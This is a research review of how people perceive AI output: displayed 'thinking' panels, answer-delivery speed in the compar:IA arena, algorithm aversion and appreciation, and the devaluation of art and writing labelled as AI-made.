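Many chatbots now show text about what they are "thinking" while the user waits. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with two problems of their own, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel with a statement for five seconds before each answer. One group's statement was about being supportive and understanding, and the other's was about providing reliable knowledge and expert guidance. A third group saw no panel.

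The researchers had GPT-4o write the panel's sentence or two about the chatbot's values and used a separate instruction, the same for all three groups, to produce the advice, so the panel did not record how the chatbot arrived at its answer. Even so, people who saw the supportive panel rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for those who saw no panel. The expert panel raised scores for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Neither panel reliably changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again.

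Both panels came with the same five-second pause, so the study can't show whether the words or the wait caused the differences between seeing a panel and seeing none. But people found the chatbot more emotionally responsive after the supportive panel than after the expert one, so the wording mattered.

Participants' comments suggest that some took the display as evidence of effort. One person who saw the expert panel felt that the chatbot "was working for me", while someone who saw no panel complained of "minimal effort". The display also disappointed one participant, who expected a strategic, personal reply, got something basic, and wrote that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Buell and Norton's dating site caused similar disappointment when it worked visibly and then offered an unattractive match. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether such displays lead people to accept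 wrong answers.

### A random draw in the French government's chatbot arena

Participants in these experiments did tasks that researchers had set or judged a chatbot that researchers had built. Chen and colleagues studied the same question among people who had come for their own reasons to compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a request, two AI models answer it side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie before the site reveals the models' names.

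In March 2026, to save money, compar:IA began storing the models' answers to opening requests. When a visitor sent a request that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either asked the model for a fresh answer, which the visitor watched being written, or replayed its stored answer. The programmers had intended replays to appear in pieces, like live writing, but a bug shortened the pauses. A typical replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same kind of request.

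When a replayed answer faced a fresh one and the visitor chose a winner, the replayed answer won only 22% of the 474 votes. The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better, if anything, because they "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable". Chen and colleagues then compared answers to the same request, using all 1,005 votes with a winner in which the draw could have affected at least one answer. A replay cut an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34).

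A fresh answer may be worded differently from a stored one, so Chen and colleagues also followed 265 stored texts that had won or lost votes both when fresh and when replayed. These texts won 57% of those votes when visitors watched them appear and 29% when they were replayed. The weakness of this comparison is that every text was shown fresh first, rather than in random order. The random draw doesn't have that problem, and it gave similar results.

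Part of the penalty came from the contrast between the two halves of the screen. Visitors could also give each answer a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were fresh. An answer was 3.0 percentage points less likely to get a thumbs-up when it was replayed beside a fresh one. When both answers were replays, the drop was 1.4 points, or about a quarter of the 5.6% rate, so people marked down instant answers even when nothing beside them was still being written.

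The evidence covers only requests that several people sent in the same words. Many were short or came from school exercises, and the ten most common made up 62% of the answers the site could have replayed. Leaving out the request with the most votes barely changed the result. It is still unknown whether the penalty is as large for long, unusual questions.

### What voters said was wrong

Visitors could attach labels to their votes, but the labels were about content and rarely let them say that an answer had appeared too suddenly. Compared with the same text shown fresh, a replayed text was 23 percentage points less likely to be called complete, 12 points more likely to be called superficial and 7 points more likely to be called incorrect.

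The last of these contradicts what Efendić and colleagues found, since the faster answer seemed less accurate. It is also worrying for anyone who reads such labels as reports of errors, because the wording of the answer had not changed. But voters chose the labels at the same time as the winner, so someone who had already decided against an answer may have looked for a respectable reason without believing that any statement in it was false. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether voters' beliefs about accuracy had changed or voters were only justifying their choice.

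### Longer waits earned nothing

If people had been rewarding time itself, answers that took longer to write should have won more votes. This is difficult to test because hard questions, long answers and stronger models all involve longer waits. Chen and colleagues therefore used server congestion, which slows a provider's answers whatever the visitor has asked. For each answer, they measured how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day, after allowing for the length of the text, and checked whether answers slowed by congestion won more or fewer votes.

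They found no reliable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling the time ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. By comparison, an answer with about 2.7 times as much text won 13.9 points more often. The estimate relies on the assumption that congestion affects votes only through time, which may not be quite true, since the models wrote slightly less reasoning text on busy days. A small preference for answers that seemed more deliberate could also have cancelled out a small penalty from impatience with waiting.

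This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed the first word but kept the pace of writing the same. In the arena, congestion slowed the whole answer, and visitors could see most of it being written. The arena also shows both answers only once both models have started, so if one is slow to begin, the visitor may not know which model caused the delay. A pause before the first word could therefore make an answer seem more thoughtful in a laboratory without winning it any votes in the arena.

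Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in about 23% of the conversations in this part of the study, and each doubling of the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was nearly two minutes, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in nearly 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Some people may have stopped because they had what they needed, so these figures do not measure the value of the lost questions.

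### Perceived effort or easier reading

Perceived effort is one explanation for the penalty on instant answers. An answer that fills the screen in a third of a second looks prewritten, while one that appears gradually looks as if the model is working on it. This would be the labor illusion in a new setting, where the gradual appearance of the answer serves as the display of work.

The other explanation is that text which appears gradually is easier to read. Readers follow it line by line, whereas they may skim a full page and miss much of it. A voter who skimmed an answer could sincerely call it incomplete. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people rated the quality of text slightly higher when it appeared a little faster than they could read, which was also the pace they found most comfortable.

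A replay simultaneously changed the speed of the answer, the way it appeared and the time available to follow it. Both explanations predict that an instant answer will do worse and that extra time will add little once the text appears at a readable pace, so the results fit either one.

The penalty was about 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. Either explanation would fit a larger penalty for longer answers, because a long block of text is both harder to read and less believable as something written in an instant. The estimate for short answers is also very imprecise, ranging from no penalty to about 39 points, and a test across all lengths found no reliable trend.

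Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether people prefer gradual text because they believe it reflects effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would see an answer appear on the same schedule, either gradually or mostly in a final burst, and half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If those people had a weaker preference for gradual text but found it just as comfortable to read, the preference would probably come from a belief about effort. If their preference did not weaken, easier reading would be the better explanation. Readers could also estimate the chance that a particular statement is true, which would show whether delivery changes what people believe about accuracy.

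This question matters to a provider deciding whether to slow down a stored answer. Slowing it down helps users if gradual text is easier to understand. If gradual text only makes the machine seem to have worked harder, the delay raises users' opinion of the answer and takes up their time without helping them.

### What this does to providers and rankings

A provider can change how good an answer seems without changing its text. It decides whether to store answers, how fast to release the text and what to show during the wait, often based on cost. Techniques that make a model write faster could have the same effect as replaying a stored answer if the text starts to arrive faster than people can read it, although Chen and colleagues did not test that.

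Blind votes are one of the main ways people compare AI models, and these differences affect the rankings built on them. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but an arena replays one in ten of the first model's answers and always shows the second model's fresh. If each replay lowers the first model's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points, it wins 47.4% of the votes instead of 50%, and anyone reading the ranking would conclude that it writes slightly worse. If the arena replayed both models' answers equally often, the penalties would roughly cancel.

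An arena meant to rank writing quality can show every answer in the same way, or record how each one appeared and adjust for it, as some already do for length. An arena meant to rank the whole service has reason to count delivery, but its votes will still not fully reflect how waiting affects users. When both models are slow, one still wins, and a visitor who gives up and leaves counts against neither. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the rate of follow-up questions beside the votes.

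The studies disagree on whether to slow answers down deliberately. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might pace answers even when the model could respond sooner. They acknowledge that a staged pause can mislead people into crediting a system with reasoning it did not do, and that beginners may be especially likely to overtrust slow answers. They recommend that providers who use timing to shape users' impressions tell users so or let them control the timing. Chen and colleagues see no support for adding delay, because longer waits did not win more votes and reduced follow-up questions, but they do support testing whether stored answers should appear at a readable pace.

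## When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

The experiments on speed measured how good an answer seems to people who already have it. Older research examines whether people will let a machine make the judgment at all. In most of this research, the algorithm is a formula that combines a few facts about a case in a fixed way to make a prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such formulas with human judges and found that the formulas did better. A later review of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that their average advantage was about 10%. Many of the professionals whom the formulas outperformed did not believe the results.

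Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion. Strictly, the term applies only when people choose human judgment over an algorithm they know to be at least as accurate. A patient who prefers a good doctor to a poor diagnostic program is not averse to algorithms in this sense, though many studies would count the choice as aversion.

### Watching a good model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers for an MBA programme. Participants saw facts about real past students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and early career success. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made its predictions from the same facts.

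Three of the four groups of participants began with 15 practice students. One group made forecasts and then saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's. The control group skipped the practice. Everyone then faced 10 more students. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their pay for all 10, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

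The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But participants who had watched the model during practice were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing themselves make larger mistakes than the model did not reliably make them less willing to rely on their own judgment.

The result held when Dietvorst and colleagues changed the task. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had done the MBA task earlier, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it.

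Across the five studies, 83% of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own results gave lower estimates, about 16 for the model and 9 for themselves. Both estimates were still far too high. This group correctly believed that the model was better than they were at exact predictions, yet they were less willing to bet on it than people who had seen no forecasts.

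Among people in that experiment who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing the errors changed the bets of a minority in this group, though the paper's title, which says that people "erroneously avoid" algorithms, may suggest a wholesale rejection.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same researchers then looked for ways to get people to keep using a good but imperfect model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a standardized maths test. They told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

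When people had to choose between using a model's forecasts unchanged and using their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

When people could change the model's predictions, the size of the change allowed hardly affected how many chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. A change of 2 percentiles does little about an average error of 17.5, so expecting to correct the model can't be why most of these people chose it. Those with a limit of 2 changed the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

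A further experiment tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how far off their forecasts had been. They made 10 forecasts by an assigned method, saw their average error and then chose a method for 10 more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way, most of them with adjustments. People who had been free to adjust the model in the first round were more likely to use it without adjustment in the second (30%, against 12% of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged). But the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had seen no evidence of how poor their own judgment was.

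In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used it unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted it without limit missed by 20.3, and people who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited option did better overall.

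An organization with a good model could therefore allow small edits. Some would make forecasts worse, but forecasts could still be better overall because more people would use the model. This depends on the model having as much information as its users. A sales manager who has just heard that a big customer is leaving should be able to change a forecast by more than a few points.

### Algorithm appreciation

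People who have not watched an algorithm fail often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed this by measuring how far a piece of advice moves someone's estimate. Participants make an estimate, see the advice and then make a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they travel:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

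Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears that an adviser guessed 60, and settles on 50:

(50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The formula is undefined when the first estimate already matches the advice. It also measures only how much the advice influenced the person, not whether it improved the estimate. If the jar holds 42 sweets, the advice has increased the error from 2 to 8, but the weight is still 0.5.

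In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. Some read that it was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The weight of advice averaged 0.30 for the human label and 0.45 for the algorithm label (d = 0.42).

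People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

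People are somewhat less willing to rely on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, and when it was their own, 66% did. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may be confidence in oneself, since people also underuse advice from other people. They usually give that advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, although a weight of 0.5, which averages their own guess with an equally good stranger's, would be more accurate on average.

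These findings are consistent with the MBA and airline experiments, where Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or had no clear preference before they saw any forecasts. Logg and colleagues studied people at that stage. Many real decisions are made then too, because the result of a long-range forecast may not arrive for years.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice was the guess of one person picked from a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. A participant's own guess was only one among 315, so the best policy was to adopt the algorithm's answer almost entirely. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's 0.24. They showed algorithm appreciation, but they underused the algorithm's advice by more than they underused the person's.

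Professionals made even less use of advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, the accuracy comparison used only three questions, one of which came with poor advice, and the professionals differed from the public in other ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 were men).

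### What the combined studies show

Hundreds of experiments have compared how people react to humans and machines, and two meta-analyses of such studies appeared in 2025. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

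*How we really judge AI* (2025), an MIT article on the study, reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for others, such as therapy and job interviews. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, adds predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's period to the tasks for which people tend to prefer AI.

The supplement to the paper by Qin and colleagues reports the average effect for each combination of conditions, with eight outliers removed. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

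| | Little need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI thought more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI thought less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The bottom row shows that people prefer humans when they think the AI is worse at the job. This preference is often sensible, and it is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if they know that the AI is at least as accurate. The figure of −0.43 is a better candidate for aversion, because it comes from tasks where people are thought to see the AI as more capable. Even on those tasks, people may care about something other than accuracy, such as whether a therapist knows them personally.

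Qin and colleagues grouped the studies by having coders rate each decision context, so the framework describes which kinds of studies find which results. Contexts that seem to need personal treatment, such as medicine, may also differ in their stakes or in whether people are used to machines in them. Results also vary widely within each group. For tasks in the top left of the table, the effect in most new studies would fall between −0.14 and 0.67 (80% prediction interval).

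*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a person judging the human option would respond more favourably than a person judging the AI about 56% of the time. Results varied widely between studies, with a 95% prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new experiment could find either a strong aversion to AI or a strong preference for it and still be consistent with the earlier ones.

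The average effect was −0.27 when the AI was compared with a human expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. This helps explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation, since their human advisers were mostly ordinary participants. About four-fifths of the effect sizes that Zehnle and colleagues collected came from comparisons with an expert. The average also varied with performance, from −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human to −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. The last figure is not reliably different from zero. Most of the effect sizes (275 of 440) came from studies that did not specify how well the AI performed, so participants had to guess.

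Aversion has also shrunk. Studies from 2015 to 2019 averaged −0.42, and those published since 2020 averaged −0.12. In the newer studies, judgments of competence and performance average almost zero (0.02), while feelings about AI (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) remain slightly negative. People may have become used to AI, or researchers may have moved to different systems and tasks, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Neither meta-analysis covers the chatbots of 2026, because the latest studies included were published in 2022 (Qin and colleagues) and 2023 (Zehnle and colleagues).

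How much aversion studies find depends partly on their design. When the same people judged both the human and the AI, the average effect was −0.38, twice the −0.19 found when separate groups judged one each. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects also shrink as experiments become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their results support this only weakly. Experiments that paid people according to their choices, or measured what they did, found somewhat less aversion than others, but the differences could be due to chance. The 21 effect sizes from field settings averaged −0.25, no smaller than the rest.

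The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues find that a preference for AI is stronger for physical robots than for software, whereas Zehnle and colleagues find that robots drew the most negative responses of all (−0.83). Only 13 of the effect sizes in the second analysis concern robots, so the disagreement may result from which few studies each team included.

### Why people might avoid algorithms

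Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people forgive errors in themselves and others that they do not forgive in a machine. In the MBA experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both sets of forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in both groups (2.70 and 2.66).

This explanation would be doubtful if people lost equal confidence in a human and a machine after seeing the same errors, or kept following a machine that had failed. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer system's arguments after seeing it err. A simpler explanation for the drop in confidence is that people initially expected more of the model than of themselves, so the same level of error disappointed them more. A clean test would give people equal expectations of both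 and then show them identical mistakes. Even if the first explanation is right, it is incomplete, because some participants refused the model without seeing it make any mistakes.

The adjustment experiments suggest instead that people want control. But this doesn't fully explain why they avoid algorithms, because Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing it perform even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, which they couldn't control either. The 2016 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues also reports a test with 2,014 people in which letting them adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69%. It raised the share choosing another person's forecasts by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%.

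People therefore seem to dislike handing a decision over completely to either a machine or a person. This can explain why someone prefers their own judgment to an algorithm's, but not why they would prefer a stranger's. Control still seems to affect how people react to AI in general. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy.

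A third possibility is that people accept machines for tasks that seem to involve calculation and reject them for tasks that seem to involve taste or feeling. Some evidence fits this. In studies of book, film and joke recommendations, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software.

The explanation predicts a clear difference between objective and subjective tasks, but the meta-analyses don't find one. Zehnle and colleagues' averages were −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Qin and colleagues had coders rate how analytical and how emotional each task was, and neither rating explained when people preferred AI. Logg and colleagues' participants also followed an algorithm more than people when predicting romantic attraction. But that question had a right answer, because they were predicting a stranger's reactions, and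 they might have felt differently about an algorithm that chose their own partner.

Jackson Lu, a co-author of the study by Qin and colleagues, emphasizes people's wish to see themselves as unique. According to this explanation, a job applicant avoids a screening program because it seems to treat everyone by the same rule and so miss what is special about them. The explanation would be weaker if people were just as averse to algorithms when the decision was not about a person, or if they resisted algorithms equally whether or not the algorithms considered individual circumstances.

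The evidence on both points is unfavourable but not decisive. The MBA participants thought they were better than the model at treating each student individually. The airline participants did not think this about states, yet they also lost confidence in the model after watching it make predictions. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, studies in which the AI took account of people's uniqueness averaged −0.13, compared with −0.24 for the others, and the difference was not reliable. The wish to be seen as unique could still matter when the decision concerns the person making the choice, as in medicine. Participants in the forecasting experiments were judging other people's futures, so their results have little bearing on that case.

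These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply at different times. A company that introduces a forecasting tool may meet little resistance until the tool has a bad month. A hospital may meet resistance to a new system before it has made any mistakes.

### Whether aversion can be reduced

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The remedies had a small average effect (g = 0.23, on a scale close to d). Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best (g = 0.55). Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms.

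Whether reducing people's aversion to an algorithm is an improvement depends on the algorithm. Knowing that thousands of people found a tool useful may persuade someone to try it, but the same message would be just as persuasive for a popular tool that is often wrong. Dietvorst's adjustable forecasts raised accuracy because the model was better than the people using it. Reducing aversion to a weak model would lower accuracy, so higher use alone is not evidence of calibrated reliance.

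### Choosing who decides and valuing what they made

Algorithm aversion concerns who should make a judgment, whereas the effort heuristic concerns how much a finished thing is worth. The two can look alike when the effort heuristic is applied to machines, because in both cases people seem to give a machine less credit simply because it is a machine. But someone choosing a forecaster usually can't inspect the forecasts in advance and has to go by reputation or track record, while a reader rating a poem has the poem in front of them.

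The experiments also suggest that different beliefs drive the two reactions. In the song experiment, the human advice combined the guesses of 275 people, which surely took more work than a calculation, yet participants gave it less weight than the algorithm's. If they had judged by effort, they should have done the opposite. Similarly, people who watch a model make mistakes learn about its accuracy, not how hard it worked. The two do overlap in how people judge response time, since they took a slow prediction as a bad sign from an algorithm and a good sign from a person.

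The same person can therefore be keen on algorithms and dismissive of what they make. An investor may let a program manage her savings because she thinks it will beat a human adviser, yet refuse to pay much for a picture that a program painted. Learning how many hours went into the picture might change what she would pay for it, but would give her no reason to reconsider who should manage her money. An editor deciding whether to commission an illustration from an artist or a machine has to consider both which would do the job better and how much readers will value the result.

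## How a human or AI label changes the value of the same work

Two studies from 2023 tested whether people value the same picture less when they believe a machine made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people the same 30 paintings from Artbreeder, a website that generates art with machine learning. They randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created" for each participant. Participants rated every painting from 1 to 5 on four questions.

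Participants rated paintings higher on all four questions when the paintings were labeled as human-made. The gap was small for how much they liked a painting (d = 0.17) and how beautiful they found it (d = 0.22), and larger for how profound it seemed (d = 0.47) and how much money they thought it was worth (d = 0.61).

In the first experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 119 people each rated 28 images, half labeled as made by AI and half as made by a human. The label affected judgments of how expensive an image was (d = 0.57) and how much skill it showed (d = 0.48) more than judgments of how bright it was (d = 0.21). More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two groups apart without the labels.

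Horton and colleagues' overall effect of d = 0.51 can't be compared directly with the 0.14 in Todasco and Cesare's story study, because the two figures are on different scales. Horton and colleagues' participants rated both human-labelled and AI-labelled images, so the 0.51 is the average gap, only 0.18 points, divided by how much the gap varied from person to person. People differ much more in how generously they rate than in how much a label changes their ratings, so the same gap looks bigger on this scale. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 70% of people gave the AI-labelled images lower ratings on average.

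### Side-by-side comparison

Participants who rate both human-labelled and AI-labelled images can compare them directly. Horton and colleagues removed that comparison in a second experiment with 415 people, in which one group saw only AI labels and another saw no labels. People still rated the AI-labelled images as less expensive and less skilful than the unlabelled ones. But they no longer rated them reliably lower on qualities such as colour and complexity, and 87% of those who saw only AI labels thought the vast majority of the images counted as art. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis of reactions to AI found a similar pattern, with aversion twice as strong when the same people judged both the human and the AI.

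When people compare human-labelled work with AI-labelled work, some of the gap in ratings arises because the contrast raises ratings of the human-labelled work. In Horton and colleagues' third experiment, 405 people rated two paintings they believed were oil paintings for sale at a private gallery. They rated the aesthetic qualities of a second painting labelled human-made higher if the first had been labelled AI-made than if both were labelled human-made. A preregistered experiment with 789 people found the same for creativity. An illustrator whose work appears next to labelled AI images may therefore gain from the contrast. A study in which everyone judges both will include that gain in its estimate of the penalty on AI.

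### Sixteen experiments on fiction and poetry

The largest body of evidence concerns writing. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated creative or descriptive text. But a later paper from the same project, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), found that disclosure lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024.

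In most of these experiments, each person read one poem or story written by ChatGPT. Some were told that an AI model had written it, and others that "a participant in a prior study" had. Because the supposed human author was an anonymous amateur, a professional writer's prestige can't explain the penalty.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the penalty, but none of their changes reliably reduced it. They varied whether the text was a poem or prose, whether its narrator spoke in the first or third person, and how emotional it was. They asked some readers to judge it for coherence and objective quality and others to judge it as art. Some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI. Others saw an AI author presented with a name, a gender and a portrait.

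Several of these remedies had an effect in one experiment that did not replicate. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people in an experiment with 2,739 readers, but not in the next one, with 3,510. Giving the AI a human personality made the penalty worse in an experiment with 864 readers but made no reliable difference in two repeats.

The last experiment used human-written stories that had won a writing competition, to test whether the penalty applied only to mediocre writing. The 1,572 readers rated a story 0.393 points lower if they thought an AI model had written it and 0.390 points lower if they thought a person had written it with an AI model's help. In an earlier experiment, 665 readers also rated AI-assisted work no higher than work by AI alone. By contrast, Horton and colleagues found that people valued paintings by an artist working with AI less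 than human paintings but more than AI ones.

Dolan (2026) points out in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology. The data also end in June 2024, so they can't show whether the penalty has since shrunk, as aversion to AI in general seems to have.

### Why a smaller study found no penalty

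Todasco and Cesare found no reliable difference in ratings between the human byline, J. Taylor, and the AI byline, Claude, although readers thought Taylor had spent far longer on the story.

The smaller study's ratings are compatible with the larger study's. A 6.2% drop from the human byline's average would be about 0.29 points (d ≈ 0.21), well inside the wide confidence interval for the smaller study's result. With groups that small, an experiment has only about a 25% chance of detecting such an effect, and it would need about 370 readers per group for an 80% chance. A null result was therefore the most likely outcome even if the penalty was real.

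Even a large experiment can miss the penalty if the analysis divides the readers too finely. In the first of the 16 experiments, 1,342 people read one of six poems. The researchers found a reliable penalty when they averaged over the poems, but not when they used a regression that let the label's effect differ by poem. The main estimate in that regression described only one poem, which about a sixth of the sample had read.

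The average in the small study seems to hide different reactions. People with a positive view of AI were much more willing than others to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but attitudes to AI mattered less when it carried J. Taylor's. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human byline, while those with a high opinion showed little or no preference. The story scored lowest with no byline (4.37, against 4.52 for Claude), which is hard to explain by a dislike of AI alone. Having any named author may have helped, though the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

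### Effort or authenticity

The label clearly changes how much effort people think went into a work. It is less clear whether that belief causes the lower ratings. The main alternative explanation is authenticity, the impression that a work expresses its maker's own thought, feeling or experience.

Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation for the penalty for writing labelled as AI. In eight of their experiments, they asked readers how authentic the writing seemed. When they controlled for the answers, the penalty was generally no longer statistically detectable. Perceived authenticity still predicted ratings after they controlled for every other belief they had measured.

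But their own data also give good evidence for effort as an explanation. In all three of the early experiments that tested it, effort accounted for the entire penalty. In one of them it did so better than authenticity, and readers who gave the AI and human versions equal credit for effort preferred the AI version. Later experiments replaced the question about effort with others, so authenticity had more chances to show a consistent effect.

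In one experiment, five beliefs each explained the whole penalty for the AI label when the researchers considered them one at a time: beliefs about effort, authenticity, meaning, emotional response and how human the writing seemed. They can't all be separate causes, because their effects would add up to five times the penalty. More likely, readers who enjoyed a story less rated it lower on everything, which is a common problem in mediation analysis.

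Other studies mostly find that effort matters without comparing its influence with that of authenticity. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, conclude that people credit AI work with less effort and creativity and that this partly explains why they see it differently. Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithm Discount*, studied digital news through 41 interviews and a conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between versions of it. Their 421 respondents discounted algorithm-made news partly according to how much "love and effort" they thought had gone into it. That phrase combines authenticity with effort, and many readers probably don't separate them either. The discount also depended on the type of article and on people's curiosity about what an algorithm could write.

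An AI label can make people think less effort went into a work, even when a person made it. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, showed 618 South Korean adults a short human-made clip of either a hand writing with a fountain pen or a finger dance. Viewers thought the creator had put in less effort when the clip was labelled "AI Generated" than when it had no label. The label "Creator Made" made no difference, presumably because viewers already assumed that a person had made an unlabelled clip. A badge certifying human work may therefore do little on its own, though Horton and colleagues' contrast effect suggests that it could have more effect on a site where AI labels are common.

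Lim and colleagues found that people who saw more effort in a clip were also more willing to like, save or follow it so that the platform would show them more of the same. They attributed this partly to reciprocity, people's impulse to respond to others' effort with effort of their own, which Buell and Norton also saw in users of their travel site. But the study measured intentions, did not compare effort with authenticity, and used only one clip of each kind.

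People also seem to give less weight to perceived effort when they think a machine did the work. In a second study with 148 people, Bellaiche and colleagues found that each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a 0.23-point increase in liking for paintings labeled as human-made and a 0.11-point increase for those labeled as AI-made. This resembles the forecasting experiments, in which people expected more accuracy when a colleague put in more effort, but not when an algorithm did.

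Two findings that don't rely on readers explaining their own ratings suggest that effort is a poor explanation for the effect of labels. Bellaiche and colleagues describe an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred paintings labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries, even though a forger may work as hard as the original painter. Readers also marked down AI-written and AI-assisted stories equally. If they were penalising a lack of work, the AI-assisted stories should have lost less, assuming readers thought the person had done some of the work.

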